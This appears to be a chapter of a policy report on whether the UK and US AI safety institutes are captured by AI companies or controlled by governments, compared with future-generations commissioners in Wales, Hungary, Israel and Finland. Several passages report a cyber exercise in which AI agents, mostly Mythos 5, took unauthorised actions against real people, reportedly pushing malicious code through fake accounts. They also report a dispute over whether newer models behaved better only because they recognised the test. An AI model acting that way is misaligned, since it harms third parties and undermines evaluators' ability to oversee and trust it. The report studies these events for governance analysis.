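Carpenter and Moss also distinguished weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes an agency less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to close the agency or replace it. So proof that AISI had softened a report or two would be a reason to repair it, but not necessarily to abolish it.

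The concept of capture was meant for regulators, but AISI makes no rules that a company could weaken. Its closest equivalent to a policy is its choice of what to test, how hard to test it and what to tell ministers and the public. The public interest here is fairly easy to state: AISI should find dangers before models are released and report them honestly. A captured AISI would test gently, publish late or withhold bad results.

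### The models AISI did not get

Anthropic used to give the institutes extensive access. In September 2025, it said that government testers had received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and biology research, without submitting it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before its release. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out the same week, according to Jones (2026)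 in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

Anthropic's explanation is incomplete. Its previous model, Mythos 5, had also gone only to selected American organisations, but as Ticong points out, AISI was still allowed to test it. A fuller explanation came later that month, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them.

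Three more models appeared on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) cited reports that AISI would not get these either. Neither company confirmed this or gave a reason. They declined to comment to other news organisations and did not reply to Kelly.

The timing of the first refusal looks bad for Anthropic, which might have been punishing AISI for an embarrassing report. AISI published its report on the cyber exercise, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, on 4 August, four weeks before the launch of Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

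The evidence mostly suggests a different motive. The White House request also covered OpenAI, and Anthropic continued to work with AISI on the incident. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber tests after the exercise went wrong, which might have contributed, although it did not give this as a reason. Whatever the motive, AISI lost a test but did not change what it said about anyone. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is dependence, and it would become capture only if AISI softened its work to regain access.

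The loss still mattered, because AISI had no chance to check Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.1 before launch. That assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, which is a big improvement if the figures are right. AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, which shares the same underlying model, but that version blocks the work the testers most need to see.

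In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its early access after all. He was "very confident" about the latest models but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). On 1 December AISI published tests of OpenAI's models that it had run with the cyber safeguards off. An ordinary customer can't arrange that, so OpenAI at least was still cooperating.

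CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. When it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a spokesperson said its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Such memoranda are written statements of intent and usually aren't legally binding. But an American company would find it harder to refuse CAISI than AISI, because the US government can freeze the company's exports, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

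Companies also benefit from testing. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it said that the US government, AISI and other outsiders had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026). This gives AISI a little leverage, since a company that refuses testing can't use AISI's name this way, but it also carries a risk for AISI. The June export freeze came days after the launch, over concerns that users could get round the models' safeguards. By then, Anthropic had already told customers that AISI was among the testers who had found no universal jailbreak.

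### Research agreements

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also does research with companies whose models it tests. Its December 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind extends an older model-testing arrangement to joint research on subjects such as how to monitor a model's reasoning. The memorandum also gives AISI's researchers access to some of the company's private models and data.

Joint research is useful when a company holds the best evidence, but it could lead AISI to favour questions that companies are happy to have studied. A company may gladly help to study whether a monitor can read a model's reasoning, but be less keen on a study of what happens if three firms control the AI that does most of the economy's cognitive work. To show capture, a critic would need to find a project that AISI had planned and then dropped or narrowed because a company wanted it to. The memorandum isn't evidence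 of that, though such a search would miss questions that nobody proposed.

The wider British government, rather than AISI itself, has separate memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind about using AI in public services and attracting investment. These probably put more pressure on AISI than the research agreement does, because they give ministers their own reasons to avoid a quarrel with the companies AISI tests.

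### People who change sides

People move between the institutes and the AI companies in both directions. Jade Leung, now AISI's vice-chair, worked on governance at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic.

A subtler danger than the hope of a future job is what James Kwak, in Carpenter and Moss's book, called cultural capture. Regulators can come to share an industry's view of the world because they like, admire or resemble the people in it, even if they want nothing from them. AISI's testers and the companies' safety teams read the same papers and often know one another. They may also share blind spots, for instance about whether anyone should be building these systems at all.

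Recruiting testers from AI companies could also work in the public's favour. Somebody who gives up a much larger salary to test models for the government may be more worried about AI than the colleagues who stayed, and will know where a company is likely to cut corners. If AISI released its report authors' names and internal drafts, outsiders could check whether testers who later joined a company had written gentler reports about it than their colleagues did, though there might still be too few cases to tell.

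Parliament's best-known complaint about staff movement concerns another body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, used to advise the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he accepted a senior post at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected to Clifford's Anthropic post in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She called the post a "global lobbying role" and saw "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made before they let Clifford remain chair, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusing the person from particular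 decisions.

These are good questions about exposure, but ARIA doesn't test models for the government, and Onwurah did not allege that it had made any decision in Anthropic's favour. To show capture, someone would have to find such a decision and connect it to Clifford or the company. Rishi Sunak's case is similar. He founded AISI as prime minister and took paid advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, after leaving office, saying he would give the money to charity. He no longer had any authority over AISI, but a serving minister could see that such jobs are available after leaving office.

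### Gifts of computing

The largest recent offer of help in kind also went to another part of government. OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits. At face value, the credits are worth more than the £165 million of public money that Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) listed for the initiative's laboratory and countermeasures work. The companies can easily afford them. Even if Anthropic supplied all £200 million and the credits cost it their full price, they would equal about 2% of its operating expenses last year.

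The credits may do a lot of good, since the laboratory is supposed to use AI to detect biological threats. But scientists who build their methods around two companies' models will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. They may also have to advise ministers on whether those models help people make pathogens. A sensible safeguard would be to keep that advice with AISI, which already tests the models and doesn't depend on the credits.

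AISI has accepted some industry support. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, whose backers include Amazon's cloud-computing business and Anthropic. OpenAI later added about £5.6 million. The money goes to outside researchers, so AISI could still pay its testers if a company pulled out. But the people who run such a fund may hesitate to support research that would embarrass a donor, and an outsider would learn more about that from the rejected applications than from the successful ones.

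### Counting capture in the news

In June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues presented *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the most systematic recent attempt to document these channels across AI policy. They listed 27 "mechanisms" that enable capture, including lobbying, private meetings, hype and disregard for existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles.

Twenty-five of the articles were drawn at random from 100 that researchers had collected as relevant. The other 75 were sampled from 181 suitable Reuters articles. Those 181 came from a search for news on AI policy around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025, which returned more than 24,000 results.

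Two team members read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped partly for 44 and did not overlap for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and agreed on a final set of labels. This is a legitimate method, but the low initial agreement suggests that the categories leave a lot to judgement.

The final count was 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. Ten were high-profile moves between government and industry, of which six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official still held a stake in a company while in public office. Sixteen articles contained the argument that regulation stifles innovation.

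The totals depend heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. Most lobbying happens out of reporters' sight, so the low Reuters figure doesn't mean that lobbying is rare, and the total of 249 doesn't measure how much capture there is. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive, make no claim that the mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome, and warn that relying on Reuters may have skewed the results.

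The study documents what companies did but lacks the evidence Carpenter and Moss's standard requires, that policy changed as a result. Some of the listed actions, such as overselling a product or breaking a privacy law, would count as capture only if they changed how a public body behaved. The study also covers AI policy generally, so it offers little evidence about the institutes themselves.

Birhane and colleagues mention the delay to Britain's AI bill, which comes closer to passing the test than anything AISI has done. Labour's manifesto promise of binding rules can serve as the statement of the public interest. Policy then moved away from that promise, and the companies kept a voluntary system that suited them. But the cause of the change has not been established. Technology companies certainly lobbied ministers, but ministers also wanted investment and had reason to avoid a dispute with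 the Trump administration. Separating these explanations would take documents or testimony. In any case, the government made the decision, and AISI was one of the losers because its access stayed voluntary.

### The institutes' defence

AISI's defenders say that cooperation gives its testers access that no British law yet guarantees, such as to models without safeguards and to the engineers who built them. An institute that refused to cooperate with companies would be more independent of them but would know much less.

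They can also point to AISI's publications. Its August report named Mythos 5 as the source of most of the trouble, and the criticism was serious enough that Anthropic responded with a detailed investigation. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October alongside an independent report by AISI. Both reports found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. The difference matters a lot to a developer, since good behaviour in a test means little if it depends on the model noticing the test. AISI disagreed in public less than two weeks after Narayan announced that its access would continue.

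This is good evidence against strong capture, but weaker evidence against mild, selective restraint, because AISI withholds some of its results and outsiders can't tell how many unfavourable ones it has kept private. Companies may also find some criticism easy to tolerate. AISI itself said that the exercise behind its August report did not reflect commercial use. Publishing a finding that threatened a profitable launch, while the company was still deciding what to do, would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

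There are ways to check whether AISI quietly holds back criticism of the companies it depends on. AISI doesn't need anyone's permission to test open-weight models such as Kimi K3, so a researcher could compare its reports on those with its reports on closed models that did equally badly. Consistently gentler reports on the closed models would be suspicious, although the comparison would be complicated because many of the best open models are Chinese. A better check would be for someone with security clearance, perhaps on behalf of a parliamentary committee, to compare what AISI told each company in private with what it later published. With almost no effort, AISI could also publish a list of the models it asked for and did not get.

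An institute can do its job honestly and still help the companies, because ministers have an excuse to put off a law as long as voluntary testing seems to work. Such a delay would be a fault in the government's policy, and better behaviour by AISI's staff wouldn't fix it.

### Would anyone lobby a commissioner?

Future-generations bodies at first seem much less dependent on AI companies than AISI is. The Welsh commissioner doesn't need an AI company's permission to do any part of the job, and the Welsh Government funds the office. The ways in which AISI depends on the companies apply weakly, if at all, to these bodies.

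Carpenter and Moss's test is also harder to apply to future-generations bodies, because it starts with a public interest that somebody can state. If the Welsh commissioner had supported the M4 relief road after meeting hauliers, critics would have called it capture, and the commissioner could have replied that people in 2060 would need good roads. A body that speaks for people who can't be consulted can nearly always claim that they would want what an industry wants. So a captured commissioner might be harder to expose than a captured tester, whose results another laboratory can at least try to repeat.

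The M4 dispute also suggests that businesses direct their effort at ministers and public inquiries. The employers' group CBI Wales wanted the road, while the company that owned Newport's docks at first objected to a route that would cross them. Both had good reason to concentrate there, because persuading Sophie Howe would not have settled the matter.

Hungary's first commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, had stronger legal powers and was a more natural target for industry pressure. His office objected to privately funded projects, including a straw-burning power station planned at Szerencs in the Tokaj wine region. Developers of such projects have good reason to pressure the office or the politicians above it. The ban on recent party members did not specifically protect the office from industry. Even so, the best-documented resentment of these offices comes from politicians, such as the Israeli legislators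 whose bills Shlomo Shoham could delay.

On this evidence, future-generations bodies haven't shown that they can resist AI companies, because they have mostly been too weak for the companies to bother with. AI companies do fight proposals that threaten their interests, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did with the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. If a combined design gave a commissioner real influence over when a model could go on sale, the companies would presumably lobby the commissioner too.

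A small office would be easy for an AI company to help. Credits worth 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity initiative would come to £2 million, more than the Welsh commissioner spends in a year. Free briefings and engineers on loan would cost a company even less and might be more persuasive, because the office has so few specialists to question what the company says. A ban on accepting such help would be easiest to introduce now, before any company has much reason to offer it.

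## Control by ministers and foreign governments

An AI company can offer a public body gifts or deny it access to models, but a government can replace the body's director, cut its budget or tell it to stop publishing. In 2026 the Trump administration replaced CAISI's director and reportedly told it to stop publishing. For part of that autumn, the administration also influenced which models Britain's institute could see.

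### Who appoints, pays and decides

| Body | Who chooses the head | Who can remove the head | Who sets the budget | Who decides what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute (AISI) | Ministers and senior officials | Ministers and senior officials | Ministers | AISI, for as long as ministers allow it |
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, in practice with the White House | Congress | Commerce Department and White House |
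| Welsh commissioner | Welsh ministers, after consulting a parliamentary committee | Welsh ministers, on grounds such as unfitness | Welsh ministers | The commissioner |
| Hungary's original ombudsman | Parliament, by a two-thirds vote | Parliament, on limited grounds | Parliament | The ombudsman |
| Finland's committee | Its own members | Its own members | Parliament | The committee |

British arm's-length bodies normally have a framework document, which sets out what ministers may and may not tell them to do. AISI is part of a department and has no such document. Its staff are civil servants, whose code requires them to serve the government of the day. Nobody has reported ministers stopping AISI from publishing a result, but they could do so without asking parliament.

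The Welsh commissioner has much better protection. The 2015 Act gives the holder a single seven-year term, so a commissioner has no reason to please ministers in the hope of reappointment. The term is also longer than the gap between Welsh elections. Ministers can't tell the commissioner what to conclude. In Hungary, the president nominated the ombudsman for a six-year term, and the two-thirds rule usually meant a candidate needed support from more than one party.

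Finland's committee is independent of ministers in a different way, because it belongs to parliament. But its members come from the parties in proportion to their seats, so the governing coalition normally has a majority on it.

### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, and within days replaced him with Chris Fall. Accounts of what happened differ. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department chose Fall while Burns was still onboarding, and an official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats the Washington Post's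 explanation that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic.

The director was replaced, but the motive has not been established. The reported motive is plausible, because the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military use of its models. A government might also reasonably worry about a director testing a former employer's products. But none of these accounts suggests that anyone objected to Burns's time at OpenAI, so the quarrel with Anthropic seems a likelier motive than a general concern about conflicts of interest.

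Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In May, a month after he took over, the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order, signed on 2 June, assigned the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish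 where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a detailed report on what a model can attack might help an attacker, but this does not obviously justify a general pause. The pause wasn't total. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June, and in July it published its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, so the pause may have applied mainly to American ones.

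Even CAISI's work on Chinese models seems to have narrowed. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study both.

CAISI also had little say when the government froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. It seems to have tested one of the models days beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what that model could do. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Wiles as a political strategist whose daily work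 did not usually involve AI policy.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), although in April the department had announced him as "the next Director". CyberScoop found no further explanation. Khanna's letter said the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but the news reports describe Fall's departure as a resignation, and no public evidence shows that anyone forced it.

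Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST about three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that there was still no permanent director.

That July the White House also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reported that CAISI was not among the agencies named as developing it. The omission may suggest that CAISI's standing was weak, since it tests models for the ability to exploit such vulnerabilities, but an announcement may not list everyone who will be involved. CyberScoop viewed CAISI's standing more favourably, writing that the White House had made it one of the main means of judging frontier models.

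The plan to move three officials to the White House became public in October but had started earlier. Reuters relayed a claim that about six months before, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the centre. That would have been around the time Burns left. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move.

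The arrangement changed again in November, when Jay Clayton, already director of national intelligence and the president's AI czar, took temporary charge of Cairncross's office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). CAISI is still formally a part of NIST that leads unclassified evaluations, but its senior staff may now answer partly to the head of the intelligence services, who has good reasons to keep findings secret.

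### Seventeen days

The same White House office, the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI, Politico reported on 24 September. A British official confirmed the report the next day. An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, and also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies" (quoted by Stan).

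On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the story, to which neither the companies nor the president's representatives had yet responded. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, but they appear to be counting the days between the two newspaper reports. The request must have come before the first report. If the request was also the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the disruption lasted at least 40 days.

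The White House had a fair security argument, since a new model may find flaws in American computer systems and the government would like to fix them before more people have access. But waiting for the American review could leave Britain too little time to test a model before its release. The June executive order asks companies to give the US government voluntary access up to 30 days before a wider release. If American reviewers used all 30 days, AISI would get the model on launch day, and its most intensive tests take several weeks.

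As far as anyone has reported, the White House made a request rather than an order, but Anthropic had good reason to comply after the June export freeze.

A British law requiring companies to share models would be of limited help. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company facing conflicting British and American demands could then delay its British launch. A rule about British sales would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company.

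AISI could also ask CAISI for its results, since the two have agreed to share research and testing. That would be a reasonable substitute if CAISI were free to share them, but in September 2026 CAISI had no permanent director and the new cyber benchmark was classified.

The episode is a serious problem for the idea of a national guardian. AISI had more money and staff than CAISI, and its own government supported it, yet a foreign official could interrupt its main work by making a request to two companies. Germany's new institute would be in the same position, as would an institute in any other country without a leading developer. AISI can always test open-weight models, but those lag months behind the closed ones, and irreversible harm could occur in that time.

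### The case for closeness

Some people welcomed the plan to bring CAISI's staff closer to the White House because it might get them more attention and money. Britain's experience partly supports this argument. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. If her testers found something alarming, she could tell the prime minister directly. Transformer credits AISI with more influence across government than its American counterpart, citing AISI's partnerships with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

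Closeness to ministers can also bring money quickly. British ministers funded the original taskforce without a new law, and the chancellor increased AISI's funding in October. CAISI has about $15 million this year, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. When members of Congress tried to give it much more in June, a House rule capped the amount at $20 million.

These advantages depend on particular people. Leung left both full-time posts at the same time, for personal reasons, though she stayed on as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course" but did not say that the adviser would come from AISI. The double role was also awkward because Leung's brief as adviser included economic growth, and the AI minister thanked her for setting up zones to attract AI infrastructure. An adviser with both jobs may get a warning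 to the prime minister faster, but may also be more willing to soften it.

CAISI shows that a government can control a body closely without listening to it. In 2026 officials changed its director and restricted its reports while making the biggest decisions about frontier models largely without it. Moving the staff nearer the White House might lead officials to listen to them more, but it would also make it easier for officials to tell them what to say.

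An arm's-length commissioner is usually freer to criticise ministers in public but has less access to them in private. Sophie Howe could publicly oppose the M4 relief road because ministers couldn't sack her for it, and everyone could read her argument and judge the government's response. However, she had no position inside the first minister's office. An AISI official who thought a government plan for AI was reckless could say so in private, perhaps with more effect, but could hardly give evidence against it at a public inquiry.

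A body close to ministers probably works better than a distant one when they want the truth and need it fast, as they would if a model were about to leak. Distance matters more when ministers would rather not hear the truth, as will often happen with the interests of people born in 2090, because protecting those people tends to require sacrifices from today's voters.

A government can give a body some independence while keeping it close to ministers. England's chief medical officer is a civil servant who advises ministers in private and also publishes an independent annual report. AISI's head could have a similar right to publish without losing access to the prime minister.

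### Pressure on commissioners

The future-generations bodies are less protected than their legal rules suggest. Welsh ministers choose the commissioner who comments on their work, and they fund the office. A government annoyed by one commissioner can wait for the term to end and appoint someone less critical.

A government can also weaken the office by freezing its budget. If ministers held it at £1.5 million while prices rose by 3% a year, the money would buy about 19% less after seven years. They would not need to announce or explain a cut. The commissioner would have to drop a few reviews or leave posts empty, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether ministers had meant to weaken the office or were short of money.

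Hungary's two-thirds rule worked only while no party could meet it alone. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's alliance won more than two-thirds of the seats, then used its majority to lower the ombudsman's rank. A minister can't withhold money from Finland's committee, but its members depend on their parties for promotion, and an ambitious member of the governing party has little to gain from embarrassing the cabinet.

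Even so, these bodies would be harder to silence quickly than either institute. Welsh ministers would need legal grounds to dismiss a commissioner halfway through a term, whereas the Commerce Department replaced Burns in days and didn't have to give a reason.

### What independence rules would change

Britain has a model for tougher rules in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes forecasts that chancellors often dislike. By law, the chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the office's chair, and the office has complete discretion over how it does its work. Parliament could give AISI's director similar protection, along with a budget fixed for several years and a right to publish results once security officials had removed dangerous details.

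Under such rules, officials who wanted to replace Burns in 2026 would have had to give a reason and defend it to legislators. An instruction to pause CAISI's reports would have needed a legal basis. But the White House could still have classified the results, and no British rule could have stopped it from asking American companies to keep their models in the United States.

The American bills would do less than this. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's current job into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. According to Transformer, this would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to abolish. It may well do so, but a law requiring CAISI to exist doesn't by itself protect its director or its reports.

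Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. Each of those departments also has its own priorities and a secretary who answers to the president.

Protecting the director's job may also be difficult in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president must be able to dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The bureau has broad powers, so the ruling might not cover a small testing centre, but a president who wanted to remove the centre's director could use it to make a good argument.

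The benefits of independence should be visible in what a body publishes, especially when its findings are inconvenient for the government. If AISI gained a right to publish in 2027, a researcher could compare how long it took to release results before and after, and check whether unfavourable results took longer when ministers had just signed a deal with the company concerned. This would require AISI to disclose when it finished each test, which it could do without revealing anything dangerous.

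AISI and CAISI can now also be roughly compared, because they have tested some of the same models. The safety information published by OpenAI on GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic on Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This could reflect political control, but AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and a company may not report everything a tester finds. Comparing CAISI's output before and after June 2026 would be more informative, if its staffing stayed roughly the same.

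Fewer interventions by ministers would be poor evidence of independence, because staff who know what happened to the last director may avoid awkward subjects without being told to. A public register of ministers' instructions would then be empty. Interviews with former staff, and a comparison of the tests staff proposed with the tests they ran, would be better evidence.

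## Which institutions last

A government that dislikes a guardian can also get rid of it. Two of the three commissioners for future generations in Israel, Hungary and Wales lost their independent offices within five years of starting work.

### Israel: an empty post, then repeal

Israel's Commission for Future Generations began as a private member's bill. By the commission's own account, Joseph Lapid introduced it in October 2000 and the Knesset passed it in March 2001 (World Future Council, 2016). Shlomo Shoham's five-year term as commissioner ended in 2006, the year a new government took office, and nobody replaced him. Some of his staff moved to other jobs in the Knesset and others lost theirs (Akerman and Garma, *The Commission for Future Generations*, Reichman University).

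The vacancy was more than an oversight. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 45 of the House Committee* (2006) records that Avigdor Itzhaky, who chaired the governing coalition, was already asking in October 2006 for an early debate on a bill to abolish the post. The law still remained in force for another four years with nobody in the job.

In 2010 Yariv Levin and Moshe Gafni proposed repealing the law establishing the office. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 127 of the House Committee* (2010) gives their reasons. Gafni complained that legislators already had to worry about their own legal advisers, the state comptroller and the Supreme Court, and that another overseer would further weaken elected representatives. He also said that the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the post empty, though filling the post would also have ended the breach. Rachel Adatto, from another party, thought the office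 was outdated because the environment ministry and pro-environment legislators had become much stronger since 2001.

Levin's more fundamental objection was to a commissioner making recommendations. He wanted forecasts from the Knesset's research centre instead. For a proposed railway to Eilat, he said, researchers could estimate the cost and traffic, and politicians could then argue as equals about whether to build it. But if a commissioner announced that the line suited future generations, an elected politician who disagreed would start the public argument at a disadvantage, which Levin compared to arguing with the oracle of Delphi.

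The office's defenders offered to change almost everything about it. Environmental groups and the national students' union had drafted a reformed version, which Levin thought was worse than the original. Shoham told the committee that he had dealt with 273 matters in five years, including 93 bills, and that none of his opinions had led to a Supreme Court case against the Knesset. He was willing to rely on the research centre's staff and give up the power to delay bills. The committee still backed repeal by four votes to one, and the Knesset completed it that December.

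The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes another explanation from Teschner, a Knesset researcher, who blamed the office's cost and legislators' feeling that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work". Cost probably mattered less than authority, since the sponsors turned down a cheaper office with fewer powers.

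The research centre took over the commission's research, but Akerman and Garma point out that it presents data and makes no policy recommendations. The Knesset therefore still had a source of facts about the future, but no longer had an official whose job was to say what they meant for later generations.

Five legislators tried to revive the commission in December 2021. The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations Bill* (2021) proposed a single seven-year term and included no power to delay legislation. Its notes mention two earlier attempts by another member, Miki Haimovich. None of the three bills became law.

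### Hungary: a longer title and less power

In January 2012, Hungary's government merged four ombudsmen into one office under the constitution that Viktor Orbán's party had drafted. The government said the change would make the protection of rights more uniform. The future-generations commissioner became a deputy who needs the general commissioner's approval to use most of the office's powers. Jones and colleagues report that large budget cuts came with the change.

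They suspect that Sándor Fülöp's interventions against private and government projects created political pressure to weaken him. That is plausible, but the same reorganisation demoted the ombudsman for national minorities and abolished the data protection ombudsman, so the government can't have been aiming only at Fülöp. They also think too few citizens knew about the office to defend it, although campaigners in Hungary and abroad did protest.

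In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection ombudsman's term early. The ruling didn't restore him to office, but the government at least had to answer for its actions. No comparable EU law protected a commissioner for future generations, though one might have given the office a stronger defence.

Hungary's constitution now makes a deputy commissioner responsible for protecting the interests of future generations, but the deputy has much less power to act alone than Fülöp had.

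### What protects the survivors

Finland's Committee for the Future nearly remained a temporary experiment. Anderson cites an account in which successive governments, and other institutions that felt threatened, strongly resisted making it permanent. Two legislators, a Green and a conservative, led the campaign that succeeded in 2000. Parliament's rules of procedure now list it as a permanent committee. A majority could change those rules, but every sizeable party has members on the committee and would lose those seats if it were abolished.

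Finnish politics also helps the committee last. No party has won a majority since independence in 1917, so parties are used to working together. Committees also normally meet in private, where members gain less from quarrelling. Anderson doubts that the arrangement would work as well in Britain or the United States. He also asks whether a body that depends on agreement between parties has to avoid the questions that divide them, such as how much the state should intervene in markets. If so, the committee may have lasted partly because it avoids those questions.

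Wales chose a statute after seeing how easily a body without one could be abolished. The UK's Sustainable Development Commission often disagreed with government policy, and in 2010 ministers abolished it without having to repeal any law. The 2015 Act had support from several parties, but it gives only limited protection because the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, can repeal its own Acts.

The commissioner's modest powers probably also help the office last. A judge called the Act "vague, general and aspirational", and Emerging Europe argues that the "limits that make the office survivable also blunt its force". But the office has also had friendly ministers. Labour led every Welsh Government from the first commissioner's arrival in 2016 until the Senedd election of May 2026, so the office's survival over those ten years is little evidence of how it would fare under a party that wanted to abolish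 it. Derek Walker's term runs until early 2030. A hostile government would need a new Act to abolish the post, but it could cut the budget straight away.

Malta's guardian has had a basis in law since 2012 and mainly advises and makes proposals. A government can ignore the guardian without much political damage, so it has no strong reason to repeal the law.

The technical institutes have less legal protection than any of these, but the two oldest have already survived changes of party. Britain's AISI was eight months old when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and it also survived the end of its parent department two years later. The American institute survived Donald Trump's return in January 2025, though under a new name. Both governments seem to have kept their institutes because they found the testing useful. That protects the institutes only while ministers want their work.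 The Sustainable Development Commission lost the same protection when it became a nuisance.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 and gave it no power to block anything. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, sat on its board. It therefore had a basis in law, cross-party ownership and weak powers, the three things that supposedly make such bodies last.

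The US Office of Technology Assessment lasted 23 years. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress's own budget. The office cost a little over $20 million a year, and critics said its reports took too long and repeated work other agencies could do. Some Republicans fought to save it, but Congress ended its funding and the office closed in September 1995.

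Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it, but several attempts have failed. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team that does some of the same work. For most of the years between the office's closure and then, as the internet became part of daily life, Congress had very little technology assessment of its own.

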